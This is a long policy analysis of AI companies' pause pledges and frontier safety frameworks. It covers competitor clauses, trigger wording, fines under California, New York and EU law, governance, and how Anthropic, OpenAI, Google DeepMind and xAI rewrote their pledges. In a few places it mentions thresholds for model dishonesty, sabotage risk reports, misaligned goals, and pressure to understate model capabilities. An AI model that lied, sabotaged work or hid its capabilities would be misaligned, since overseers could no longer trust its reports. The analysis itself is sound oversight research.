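OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information showing that they are stronger. The announcement matters most to a rater, because it would show outsiders that the exception was in use. When OpenAI introduced the clause,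 Fortune (2025) reported that the policy changes split safety and security experts, several of whom commended the company for releasing the update voluntarily.

Some of these texts have since changed. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, removed its unilateral pause commitments, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also updated their frameworks. The passages above still illustrate how competitor clauses work, but a rater would have to check each against the current text before scoring it.

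#### The worry that standards fall together

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to know that a rival's model is as capable as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, and it would know even less about a rival's model.

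The third condition often fails even when the first two hold. A terrorist may not know that a model with weaker safeguards exists, or may get more help from two models than from one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second model like it would roughly double the chance.

Safety standards could fall quickly or gradually. In a race to the bottom, one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others soon follow. In the gradual version, each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small. If six companies in turn each raise the total risk by 3 percent, it ends up about 19 percent higher, although no company made a decision that looked reckless.

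The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes the case for competitor clauses in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed standard also ignores changes in the world outside AI. The Forum acknowledges the opposite danger, which it calls "risk creep", and leaves the question open. One approach it mentions is for companies to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and to share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them.

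The argument about handicaps is partly right, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. That gives a company a reason to want an exception, but it isn't evidence that using the exception would be safe. Williams and colleagues note how strange the same argument would sound from an aviation company that asked a regulator for looser safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The Forum's compromise would make comparisons easier, but the baseline could still fall.

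A rater estimating the chance that a company takes the promised action should count any use of an exception as a case in which the company did not take it, regardless of the justification. The exception would apply when rivals are close behind, as they are likely to be when a pause comes due. A company that uses the exception has not broken its pledge, so the case would not appear in a record of broken pledges.

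### Pausing only if rivals pause

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these endorsements depend on other companies. Several well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company promised to go first. The proposals also did not define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would adjudicate.

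These statements fail both the test for a measurable trigger and the test for exceptions, because their conditions depend partly on what rivals do. No company can violate its endorsement, however dangerous its models become, until someone writes the agreement that the statements refer to.

Conditional promises of this sort can work. If every major developer signed the same text, promising to stop once all the others had signed, the last signature would bind them all. That requires a common text with a trigger and an adjudicator, which the endorsements lack. A rater should record the endorsements as policy positions and give them no points as pause pledges.

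### What precise wording cannot fix

A precise threshold may be far too lenient. METR quotes xAI's limit for deployment as a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the results could check whether a model meets this limit, but a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

The number may also measure the wrong thing. xAI uses MASK as a sign of loss-of-control risk, but a model could be honest on this test and still be hard to control. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats computing power as a proxy for risk, based on a past correlation. If that correlation weakened, a company could count the computations exactly and still misjudge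 the model's risk.

Setting a precise threshold early can also lock in a mistake. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic declined to set a threshold for cyberattack capabilities, arguing that by the time models had these capabilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report a related argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand. Keeping numerical thresholds but adding a dated procedure for revising them would address much of the worry about mistakes.

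Precise wording may even be a sign that a company faces little pressure to carry out its pledge. On 24 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, the highest mark went to a company outside the five they count as leading in capability. They suggest that the leaders could learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models can write ambitious policies because they face less pressure to carry them out. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Until someone compares wording with later conduct, a rater should credit specific wording for making failure easier to detect, but treat it as only weak evidence that the company will comply.

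### A vague clause rewritten

The following clause combines Microsoft's trigger with hedges of the kind that Stelling and colleagues found elsewhere. No company has published this exact sentence.

> If a model provides a meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor's ability to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, the company may delay release until appropriate safeguards are in place, taking into account comparable models already available.

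A checkable version is longer. Its numbers are illustrative.

> Before each release, an independent evaluator named in this policy will run a trial with 100 people who have a science degree and no weapons training. All will attempt the same harmless stand-in tasks. Half will use the model without its safeguards, and half will use only tools that were available at the end of 2023. If at least 1.5 times as many people finish the tasks with the model as without it, the company will not release the model until the evaluator finds that expert testers obtain useful answers to fewer than 1 percent of prohibited requests. The company will publish the results and its decision within 30 days of the trial and before any release. It will make no exception because of models that rivals have released. It may change these numbers only for models whose trials have not begun, and it will publish its reasons.

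A rater can score a clause on each of the four tests, giving no points if the clause does not address the test or depends on an undefined word, one point if the wording is firm but outsiders could not check it, and two if the wording is firm and outsiders could check it.

| Test | Vague clause | OpenAI's self-improvement clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | 0 | 1 | 2 |
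| Response named in advance | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deadline | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

OpenAI gets one point for its trigger because it gives a ratio but leaves key terms undefined. It gets one for its response because it firmly promises to halt but has not described the safeguards that would end the halt. Its competitor clause has stated conditions, but the company decides whether they hold. A score of 3 out of 8 means that outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach, not that there is a 37.5 percent chance OpenAI will keep the pledge.

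The rewritten clause gets full marks partly because its author knew the tests, and a company could also write a clause to pass them. The tests also do not detect that the trial is small enough, with 50 people in each group, for chance to have a large effect on the result. Suppose 20 percent of people would finish the tasks without the model. A model that doubled this rate would trigger the clause about four times in five, and a model that gave no help would trigger it about 18 percent of the time. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 would cut these false alarms to about 6 percent, but a model that doubled the success rate would then fail to trigger the clause about half the time. The company can reduce both errors by recruiting more people, at greater cost. Whichever threshold it chooses, outsiders would know the rule before the trial and could compare the published result with what the company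 did next.

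## Who can enforce a pledge and what breaking it would cost

Outsiders may be able to prove that a company has broken a pledge and still have no way to penalize it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, but every AI company would like to look careful, including one that plans to ignore its pledge. A costly signal is better evidence because it is an action that is worthwhile for a sincere company but not for an insincere one. An example is giving an outside body the legal power to block a release, since a company that already intends to keep its pledge gives up little by doing so.

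A company can also mean what it promises and still break the promise later. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his captive, but fears the captive will go to the police. The captive gladly promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the captive to confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail, so that breaking the promise would hurt the captive.

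Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in government policy in 1977. A government that wants to keep people off a flood plain announces that it will never build flood defenses there. People know the government will prefer to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. A pause pledge can have the same problem. When a company writes the pledge, it gains trust from regulators and staff and gives up almost nothing. By the time the trigger occurs, it has already benefited from that trust and paid for the training, and a pause would only delay its income.

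A company that cares only about its own interests will therefore keep its pledge if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that someone catches and penalizes a breach, L is what the company would then lose, and G is what it gains by going ahead. Suppose going ahead is worth $50 million and a penalized breach would cost $80 million in fines, customers and staff. If p is 0.5, the expected penalty is $40 million and the company breaks the pledge. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is $56 million and the company keeps it. Leaders who fear the catastrophe itself will see less to gain from going ahead, but a rater can hardly measure that fear.

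### Grading whether a company will follow its framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists things to look for before any trigger occurs. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators, and a rater grades each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Two criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and two cover how far outsiders can check. The other three, grouped under adherence, cover whether the company will follow the framework. The rubric uses "credibility" to mean that the framework would work if followed, so a high credibility grade is not evidence that the company will follow it.

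The table lists the adherence criteria with their nine indicators. The last column applies them to a pause pledge.

| Criterion | Indicators | What a rater could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitment, the developer's competence, resources committed | Whether the safeguards that would end the pause exist, or the company is paying to develop them |
| Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight | A named person who must order the pause, pay that does not depend on release dates, drills, reporting channels |
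| Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy | A safety team that product managers cannot overrule or deprive of staff and computing power |

Feasibility matters more than it may seem, because a company that has not developed the safeguards cannot know how long its pause would last. If they would take two years to build, keeping the pledge means pausing for two years, and the company would gain a lot by breaking it. Spending money on the safeguards now makes the pledge easier to keep, and an insincere company would have little reason to do so.

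The compliance and empowerment criteria mainly concern the people who carry out the framework. Alaga and colleagues suggest rewarding staff for compliance, disciplining them for breaches and protecting them from interference by, for example, the product team. But the chief executive, whom staff cannot discipline, may have the most to lose from a pause. A company could earn good grades on ownership, monitoring and resources even if its chief executive can call off a pause.

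Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but suggest that a rater who wants one could multiply scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. An advantage of multiplying is that a good plan cannot make up for a company's unwillingness to follow it. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 average 0.53, but their product, ignoring the weights, is 0.09. However, the weights would not affect the ranking, because multiplying them together gives one constant that scales every company's total equally. To make adherence count for more, a rater would have to raise its score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

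Raters could apply the rubric through surveys, expert panels that discuss and then revise their grades, or audits. Audits suit the adherence criteria best because auditors can interview staff and read internal documents, but audits depend on the company's cooperation.

### Who inside the company can stop it

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks afterward. The median score was 20 percent. Anthropic came first with 49 percent, followed by G42 with 38 and OpenAI with 35. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75 percent, higher than in any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues note that banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long used risk committees and internal auditors. For the most part, AI companies would only have to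 adopt existing arrangements.

The companies did best at writing down how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. They did much worse on giving anyone the power to resist the decision. Nine scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A written procedure helps a rater see who is responsible, but it does little to change executives' incentives if the same executives run the business and make the final decision.

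The next table separates arrangements that bind management from those that only advise it or help others discover a breach. The Anthropic entries describe version 2.2 of the company's framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

| Arrangement | Company | Effect on a decision to pause |
|---|---|---|
| The board or its risk committee makes the final decision | Naver | Binds management |
| The board can reverse a decision or order another course | OpenAI | Binds management if the board acts |
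| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Anthropic | Binds staff, but both are executives |
| The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | OpenAI | Advises |
| The company consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes and sends it reports | Anthropic | Advises |
| Outside auditors check compliance every year or so | G42, Anthropic | Helps reveal a breach |
| Staff can report breaches anonymously | Anthropic, Microsoft | Helps reveal a breach |

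Naver's arrangement is the strongest on paper because the directors decide in every case. OpenAI's directors have to overrule the company's leaders, which they can do only if they learn of a problem in time. A board committee can demand reports from the leaders, which helps, although the leaders still write them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also finds that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

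An advisory group can still be useful because it creates a record. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a halt and the chief executive refuses, directors and investigators can later find the recommendation and ask why, but outsiders may never learn of it. Even without giving the group a veto, OpenAI could strengthen its pledge considerably by promising to publish every case in which its leaders reject the group's advice.

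Audit commitments also need scrutiny. Anthropic committed to an outside review, about once a year, that would check only whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report on a model's capabilities, but would not assess whether the report was right. G42 promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Both reviews would probably come after the decisions they examine, so they would do more to detect a breach than to prevent one.

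Whistleblower channels may be the best chance of detecting a broken promise to stop training, because outsiders cannot see a training run. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 percent for its "speak-up culture". Under its framework, staff could report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and could take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But a written policy is not enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

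Drills take comparatively little effort, but few companies promise them. NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, which earned it the highest mark for escalation procedures, 75 percent. A company with a pause pledge could practice the pause by having the responsible executive order a real training run to stop, then recording how long it took and who objected. A successful drill would show that the company can stop, but it would be much weaker evidence of willingness, because the company loses very little by stopping for an afternoon.

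### California's fine for breaking one's own framework

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. Most of the law's duties apply to these developers, defined as companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

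The law therefore turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the promise. It must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance, but the legislature did not prescribe what the thresholds or safeguards should be. The Attorney General can enforce a promise that the company "will stop", but has almost nothing to enforce if the company wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. The fine makes firm wording riskier for the company, so a lawyer might well advise against it. A rater should count California's law as backing for a clause only to the extent that the clause is firm enough for the company to violate it.

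A company may also rewrite the clause. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Senate Bill No. 53 doesn't prohibit weaker versions or require the state to approve the justification. It also doesn't require advance notice, so a company could apparently adopt a weaker framework, act on it and tell the public up to 30 days later. The Attorney General might argue that the old version remained binding until the new one was published, since the law requires a company to comply with its published framework.

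So a company whose trigger has occurred can pause and give up G, break the pledge and face an expected penalty of p × L, or amend the pledge and accept any damage to its reputation. It will pause only if pausing costs less than both alternatives. If a pause would cost $12 million, a breach $100 million and an amendment $5 million, the company will amend, even if the fine is raised tenfold. The law would still have some effect, because staff, customers and legislators would see the company withdraw its promise and could respond.

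Other parts of the law make breaches easier to find. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and what else it did to follow its framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company that honestly but wrongly believed its trigger had not occurred might rely on that exemption.

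Pauses in development are harder to check. By default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential, so a rater will normally have very little evidence about training, despite having good access to evidence about releases.

The whistleblower rules partly make up for this. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the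 employee anyway. An engineer who only trains models may fall outside these rules, but California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives a new state office rulemaking power. That office could matter more than the fines, since it could ask companies about their thresholds before any of them had broken a pledge. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the office will evaluate large developers, and the state's attorney general can sue them for failing to meet reporting duties or making false statements. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

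A false claim to have followed a framework would fall under those powers, but an open departure from the framework might not. A rater should check the statute before assuming that New York, like California, penalizes the breach itself. The rater should also check the terms on which a company may amend its framework. The final act has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

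Lawmakers in both states reduced the maximum fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted California law also omits an audit requirement that appeared in a draft. An earlier Assembly analysis says the draft would have required audits of whether companies complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow.

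The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's audit law, Senate Bill 315, among the state laws in force or due to take effect. How much the law helps a rater depends on what the auditors examine. An audit that tested whether a model had reached a threshold would make it harder for a company to deny that its pledge had been triggered, while one that only confirmed that the company had a procedure would add little. The rater also needs to know when the audit duty starts, who sees the results and which version of an amended framework the auditors use.

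Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have legal duties, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. A signatory can rewrite its framework, but the new version must meet the same criteria. This limits how far a company can weaken a pledge, although it may not protect a pause clause that goes beyond what the criteria require.

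The act binds these providers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Their duties under the act began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, under Article 101 of the act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaches of the act, so a company that broke only a voluntary promise in its framework might not be liable.

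### The fine beside the cost of a delay

A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the minimum for California's full duties, takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours. A pause would not stop all of that revenue, because customers would keep paying for older models. The table compares the maximum fines with the loss from a 90-day delay, assuming the delay costs a company 10 percent of its revenue over those days. It covers a company at the California threshold and one with revenue of $10 billion, and it leaves out other costs and benefits of a delay.

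| | $500 million a year | $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost in the delay | $12.3 million | $247 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| California, if each day were a violation | $90 million | $90 million |
| European Union | €15 million | $300 million |

One California fine would not deter either company, even if the violation were certain to be caught. California's original maximum of $10 million would not have been enough either. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which Stelling and colleagues describe as legally unclear. If a court counted each of the 90 days as a separate violation, the smaller company would do better to pause if the chance of a full penalty was above about 14 percent, but the larger company would still gain by going ahead.

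The maximum European fine grows with a company's turnover. For a company whose limit is 3 percent of turnover, a 90-day delay would cost about 2.5 percent of turnover on these assumptions, so the maximum fine would deter a breach if the chance of receiving it were above about 82 percent. For a 30-day delay, the chance would need to be above about 27 percent. A year's delay would cost 10 percent of turnover, more than three times the maximum fine. A fine of this size could therefore help enforce short pauses but not the open-ended halt that some pledges describe.

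These figures leave out much of what a company would weigh. Lost revenue overstates lost profit if the company also saves on running the model, and some customers would just buy later. Others would switch to a rival for good, in which case 90 days of revenue understates the loss. A public finding that a company had broken its safety promise could drive away staff and business customers or lead to stricter laws, and these losses could well exceed the fine. A small fine may be useful mainly because someone has to investigate and establish the breach, which makes the other penalties more likely.

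### Distance from the trigger

The same pledge can cost one company far more than another. Suppose two companies promise to pause for 90 days at the same threshold, and the pause would cost either of them $247 million. One has a 60 percent chance of reaching the threshold within two years, so its expected cost is about $148 million. The other has a 2 percent chance, so its expected cost is about $5 million. Because the second company risks so little by promising, its promise is weak evidence that it would pause, even if it is sincere and uses the same wording.

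Distance may help explain why Stelling and colleagues gave the top score to a company outside the leading five on 24 of 65 criteria. Some governance scores fit this explanation. G42 scored more than twice as high as Meta, xAI or Google DeepMind, although SaferAI's help with G42's framework is another possible reason.

If all twelve companies had been equally likely to come first on each criterion, the seven outside the leading five would have led on about 38 criteria, more than the 24 they did lead on. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the companies closest to dangerous thresholds, also had the two highest scores overall. Companies further from those thresholds may give up less by making strong promises, but these scores do not show that they promise more.

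A more distant trigger also gives a company more time to change its mind. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each year that it will rewrite a given pledge. The pledge then has an 85 percent chance of still being in force when it is needed if the trigger is one year away, and about a 44 percent chance if the trigger is five years away. The 15 percent is invented, but a rater can look for a better figure in the record of pledges companies have already rewritten.

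## Pledges rewritten before they were tested

A company can avoid a pause without breaking its pledge by changing the pledge before the trigger is met. A rater who counts only kept and broken pledges will miss this kind of failure, although it is easier to observe than a breach because both versions of the text are usually public and anyone can compare them.

A company can also keep its promise to pause but rewrite the pledge to make the trigger harder to reach or loosen the standard that its safeguards have to meet.

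### Anthropic's pause pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made its pause pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomed the British government's support for such policies, wrote that it was adopting its own unilaterally, and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part.

The pledge had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, more than a year before dropping the pledge, Anthropic weakened it in a footnote, replacing this exception with the broader competitor clause described earlier.

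The table compares versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, and ASL-4 security should stop states.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
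| Pause in training | Anthropic "will pause training" if a new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security and that security is not in place | Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if it falls short of competitors who can all show that they have contained the risk |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would then acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | Anthropic promises no delay unless it has a clear lead |
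| Notice of changes | Anthropic publishes them before they take effect | Anthropic publishes them on or before the day they take effect |

The new delay promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals were all a few months away from a highly capable model and one rival was careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have contained the risk. A pause pledge would matter most in this kind of race. Even if both rivals were careful, Anthropic might not be bound to delay, because it requires strong evidence about their safeguards and expects that it will often lack the information.

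The term "highly capable" narrows the promises further, to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. A model that could help a skilled team make a new biological weapon, but could not do that much research, would apparently not trigger a delay. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund emphasize that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

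Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the delay promises do not cover. It first added wording on such pauses in April and called the change a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Every company has that freedom, so a rater has nothing to check in this sentence.

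### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defense

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 with an assessment of what had gone wrong. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government had not. Third, Anthropic thought that no company could build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. It could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

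The policy itself makes the more general argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the trigger, but they had not made the policy unworkable, since Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution without being sure they were required. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of the higher levels with RAND's SL5 security standard, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic changed from a commitment to a recommendation was SL4, one level lower. The old policy did allow that ASL-4 might not be enough. The argument about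 competitors is the strongest, but it depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge impartially.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, led the work on version 3. He also makes an argument about honesty, which Gallagher quotes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

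If the pressure was so great at the company with the strongest reputation for safety, it is probably at least as great at other companies that still have a pause pledge. A rater should therefore lower the estimated chance that those companies would acknowledge that a trigger had been met.

### The case that conditional commitments have failed

Critics had predicted the change, including Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes as writing in July 2024 that policies of this kind "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would come to act like one that maximizes profit. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described similar pressure when he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral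 commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

A deeper objection is that a promise its maker can amend at any time is hardly a commitment. Its unwritten condition is that the company's leaders still favor a pause when the time comes. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the pledge appear more binding than it was. Some critics conclude that the years spent on thresholds and tests would have been better spent on laws that slow development directly.

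In reply, Anthropic points to what the policy achieved. The ASL-3 requirement led the company to build classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to have them. Karnofsky also recommended escape clauses in his primer for cases in which a careless rival was about to build a more capable model, so he had not presented such pledges as unconditional. That is a fair defense of Karnofsky but a weaker one of Anthropic, which had advertised its policy as unilateral.

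The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the critics'. Anthropic implemented the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it could do at reasonable cost, and withdrew the pledge that might have been very expensive to keep. A rater should therefore estimate separately how likely cheap and expensive pledges are to last. A company's record of adding filters is weak evidence of whether it will keep a promise to stop training.

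Gallagher writes that the policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, which is largely Anthropic's own explanation. Williams and Freund add that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

The withdrawal may also have had no legal consequences. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. If she is right, the pause pledge was never in the text that California could enforce. A rater should find out which of a company's documents has legal force before giving a pledge any credit for being backed by law.

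### Smaller amendments at Anthropic

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, including any employee who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The main text still listed employees among the attackers covered, and the exclusion of those best placed to steal a model appeared only in a footnote.

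Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model. It said a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. It counts in Anthropic's favor that an outside expert can assess this argument. But the company relaxed the standard just as it came due, so a rater should record the timing along with the reason.

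Anthropic's commitment on automated research came even closer to being tested. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold.

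Some of the protection remained. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 along with the announcement, and it now publishes regular Risk Reports, which may cover much of what an affirmative case would have. But a rater who looked only at the new policy would not know that an older trigger had been so close to being met.

The threshold that replaced it has also changed. In version 3.0, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one would cross it. By version 3.4, the threshold would be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic specified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, so AI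 could be doing a large share of the research without meeting it.

Some of the recent changes strengthen the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the reviewers need its approval. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Labeling a whole framework "stronger" or "weaker" would hide such differences.

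### What four other companies changed

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their pause pledges. Some of the companies cited conditions that depended on competitors, and the institute's reviewers concluded that the changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share that concern. This is a reason to check the finding against the texts of the pledges, which clearly support it for Anthropic and OpenAI.

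OpenAI's 2025 halt clause is weaker than its 2023 limit on development because the halt ends once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and because the framework now has a competitor clause. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 could be stronger, but a rater should still judge the company's conduct with Astra by the 2025 version, which was in force at the time.

Google DeepMind broadened its framework but weakened its pause commitments. The Future of Life Institute credits the updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but it also tells the company to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". Version 3.0 of the framework lets Google DeepMind take rivals' weaker security into account. A company can therefore gain points for covering more risks in a revision that also makes it less likely to pause.

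xAI's changes went the other way, at least on paper. Gallagher describes its draft of February 2025 as largely placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline that xAI had set itself, and added the numerical limit on dishonesty, but no firm promise to shut a system down.

| Company | First version of pause pledge | Latest version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause whenever safety procedures fall behind | July 2026: delay only in two cases that depend on rivals | Gone as a unilateral pledge |
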